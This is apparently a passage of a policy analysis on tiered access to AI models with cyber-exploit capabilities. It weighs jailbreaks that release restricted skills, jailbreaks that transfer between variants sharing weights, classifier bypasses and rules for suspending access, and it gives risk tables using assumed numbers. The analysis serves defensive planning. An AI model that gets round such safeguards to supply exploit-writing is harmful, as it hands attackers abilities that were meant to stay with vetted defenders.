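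| A jailbreak gets plainly criminal help from both variants | Patch urgently | Add a classifier for prohibited uses, or narrow the tier until one is ready |
| Someone misuses a restricted account | No change unless they developed a jailbreak | Close the account, and suspend the tier if nobody can identify it |

Sending all requests in a domain to a weaker model is a useful step between patching the safeguards and suspending the variant. In June, this would have kept Fable available for most work while testers measured what the bypass released. It helps only if the safeguards can still recognise requests in that domain. If a jailbreak hides the subject from every classifier, the developer may have to suspend the variant.

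Rules for suspending access should depend on measurements. For example, testers could try a reported jailbreak on a fixed set of exploit tasks. If it closes more than half of the performance gap between the weaker model and the restricted variant, they could treat it as a broad release of the restricted capabilities. Without such a test, an attacker or a competitor could force a suspension just by publishing an alarming claim.

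A government could ignore agreed rules, but they would at least have given officials in June a standard option that affected only Fable. However, a cautious rule will sometimes interrupt a service over a finding that later proves minor.

### The arguments for and against tiers

The main argument for tiers is that they let defenders use powerful tools before attackers can. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this strategy *differential access* and sets out a range of approaches from open to restrictive. It recommends actively promoting lower-risk capabilities and distributing medium-risk ones in a controlled way that gives certain defenders priority.

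The strategy depends on defenders using their lead well. A Lawfare article by contributors to the IAPS report argues that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete plan for turning access into defensive capacity where organisations need it most. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to lead a larger effort.

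The R Street Institute, a US think tank, argues that finding and patching flaws is more effective than tiering access. Patching is necessary, and a hospital that can't install updates gains little from a longer list of flaws. But the two can work together, since early access gives organisations that can patch more time to do it.

Tiered access also leaves out many defenders. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes how British, European and international bodies obtained briefings or offers of access to Mythos or OpenAI's cyber model, while most of the world got neither. Attackers can choose targets in the excluded countries, so giving some defenders a head start may just move attacks there.

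A strong objection to relying on vetting alone is that the variants share weights, so one broad jailbreak of the public variant could give unvetted users the capabilities that vetting was meant to restrict. Vetted defenders would still have an advantage, because they can work openly and reliably while attackers have to keep finding new jailbreaks and avoid detection.

FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is $14,000, and a state or a criminal group could easily afford several times that. Attackers can also choose another model, such as Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI put the cost in cybersecurity at $24. Strong safeguards on Fable therefore prevent misuse only of abilities that less well-guarded models don't have.

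### Open-weight models and the lifespan of a tier

Open-weight models may soon make tiered access pointless. F5 Labs cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, less than two months after Fable 5 came out, and Kimi K3 was close to the leading models on a general index. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will have comparable cyber capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't have them already.

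Once anyone can download a model that writes exploits as well as Mythos, restricting access to that ability only inconveniences honest users. The developer can't withdraw or repair downloaded copies, and anyone who has one can remove its safeguards. This argument is sound, but it is uncertain when such a model will be available. Epoch AI's figure covers general ability, and a model can nearly match Mythos at finding flaws while remaining far behind at exploiting them, as Opus 5 does.

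A lead of a few months can still be valuable to defenders. If they repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, three-quarters will be gone after four months. New code will bring new flaws, but the repaired ones won't help an attacker who gets an equivalent model later. Tiers are therefore best as temporary measures. A developer should retest open-weight models on each restricted capability and release it to everyone when the restriction no longer protects anything. The right date may differ widely between software exploits and biological weapons, because a repair can't make everyone safe from a biological weapon.

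### The choices compared

| Choice | Leakage | Transfer | Preparation | Shared response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the capability out of the public variant | Prevents it for abilities that training can separate | Still possible, and matters more | Makes the restricted variant a less exact practice copy | Allows more separate repairs | A second training run or a modular design, and the loss of related skills |
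| Use diverse safeguards | Reduces it moderately | Reduces it if the variants run different classifiers | Makes practice less useful | Little effect | More false alarms |
| Lift one domain at a time | No effect | Reduces it if the remaining safeguards are stricter than the public ones | Fewer accounts have each capability | Lets the developer close one domain | Obstacles for work that spans domains |
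| Separate accounts and systems, and keep monitoring | Little effect | Helps detect it | Reduces it most | Lets one variant stay online | Duplicate systems and less privacy |
| Test jailbreaks on both variants | Speeds repair | Measures it | Little effect | Gives evidence for a narrower response | Access for testers |
| Set responses in advance | Shortens it | Shortens it | Shortens misuse of a known account | Reduces it most, if officials agree | Some unnecessary interruptions |

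### Redesigning one pair

This example uses two variants with identical weights, where only vetted users have access to exploit writing. The starting design reuses the earlier invented numbers, with a beta factor of 0.3 between refusal training and the classifiers. The table adds one change at a time, and the size of each improvement is assumed.

| Design | Public safeguards fail | Access control fails | Outsider gets exploit writing |
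|---|---|---|---|
| Starting design | 0.042 | 0.01 | 0.052 |
| More diverse safeguards cut the beta factor to 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.037 |
| Separate systems and better monitoring halve the access risk | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| Only half of the restricted accounts can write exploits | 0.027 | 0.0025 | 0.030 |
| The public variant lacks the skill | None | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The two improvements to access control reduce the total risk by less than 0.01, because most of the risk comes from the public variant. Removing the skill from that variant alone would have cut the starting risk from 0.052 to 0.01. After that removal, the same access improvements cut the remaining risk by three-quarters.

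If the developer can't remove the skill, faster repairs become more valuable. If a jailbreak of the public variant has a yearly probability of 0.027 and stays usable for 30 days, the expected exposure is about 0.8 days a year. Joint tests and agreed responses that cut the repair time to three days would reduce this to about 0.08 days, even if jailbreaks remained just as frequent.

Separate weights make jailbreak transfer more important for whatever the restricted variant still blocks. Suppose the developer adds a classifier against ransomware for vetted security teams, and outsiders who get into an account defeat it 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of obtaining ransomware this way is 0.0025 × 0.1 = 0.00025. If every intruder brings a jailbreak from the public variant and 8 in 17 such jailbreaks transfer, the chance is about 0.0012, nearly five times as high.
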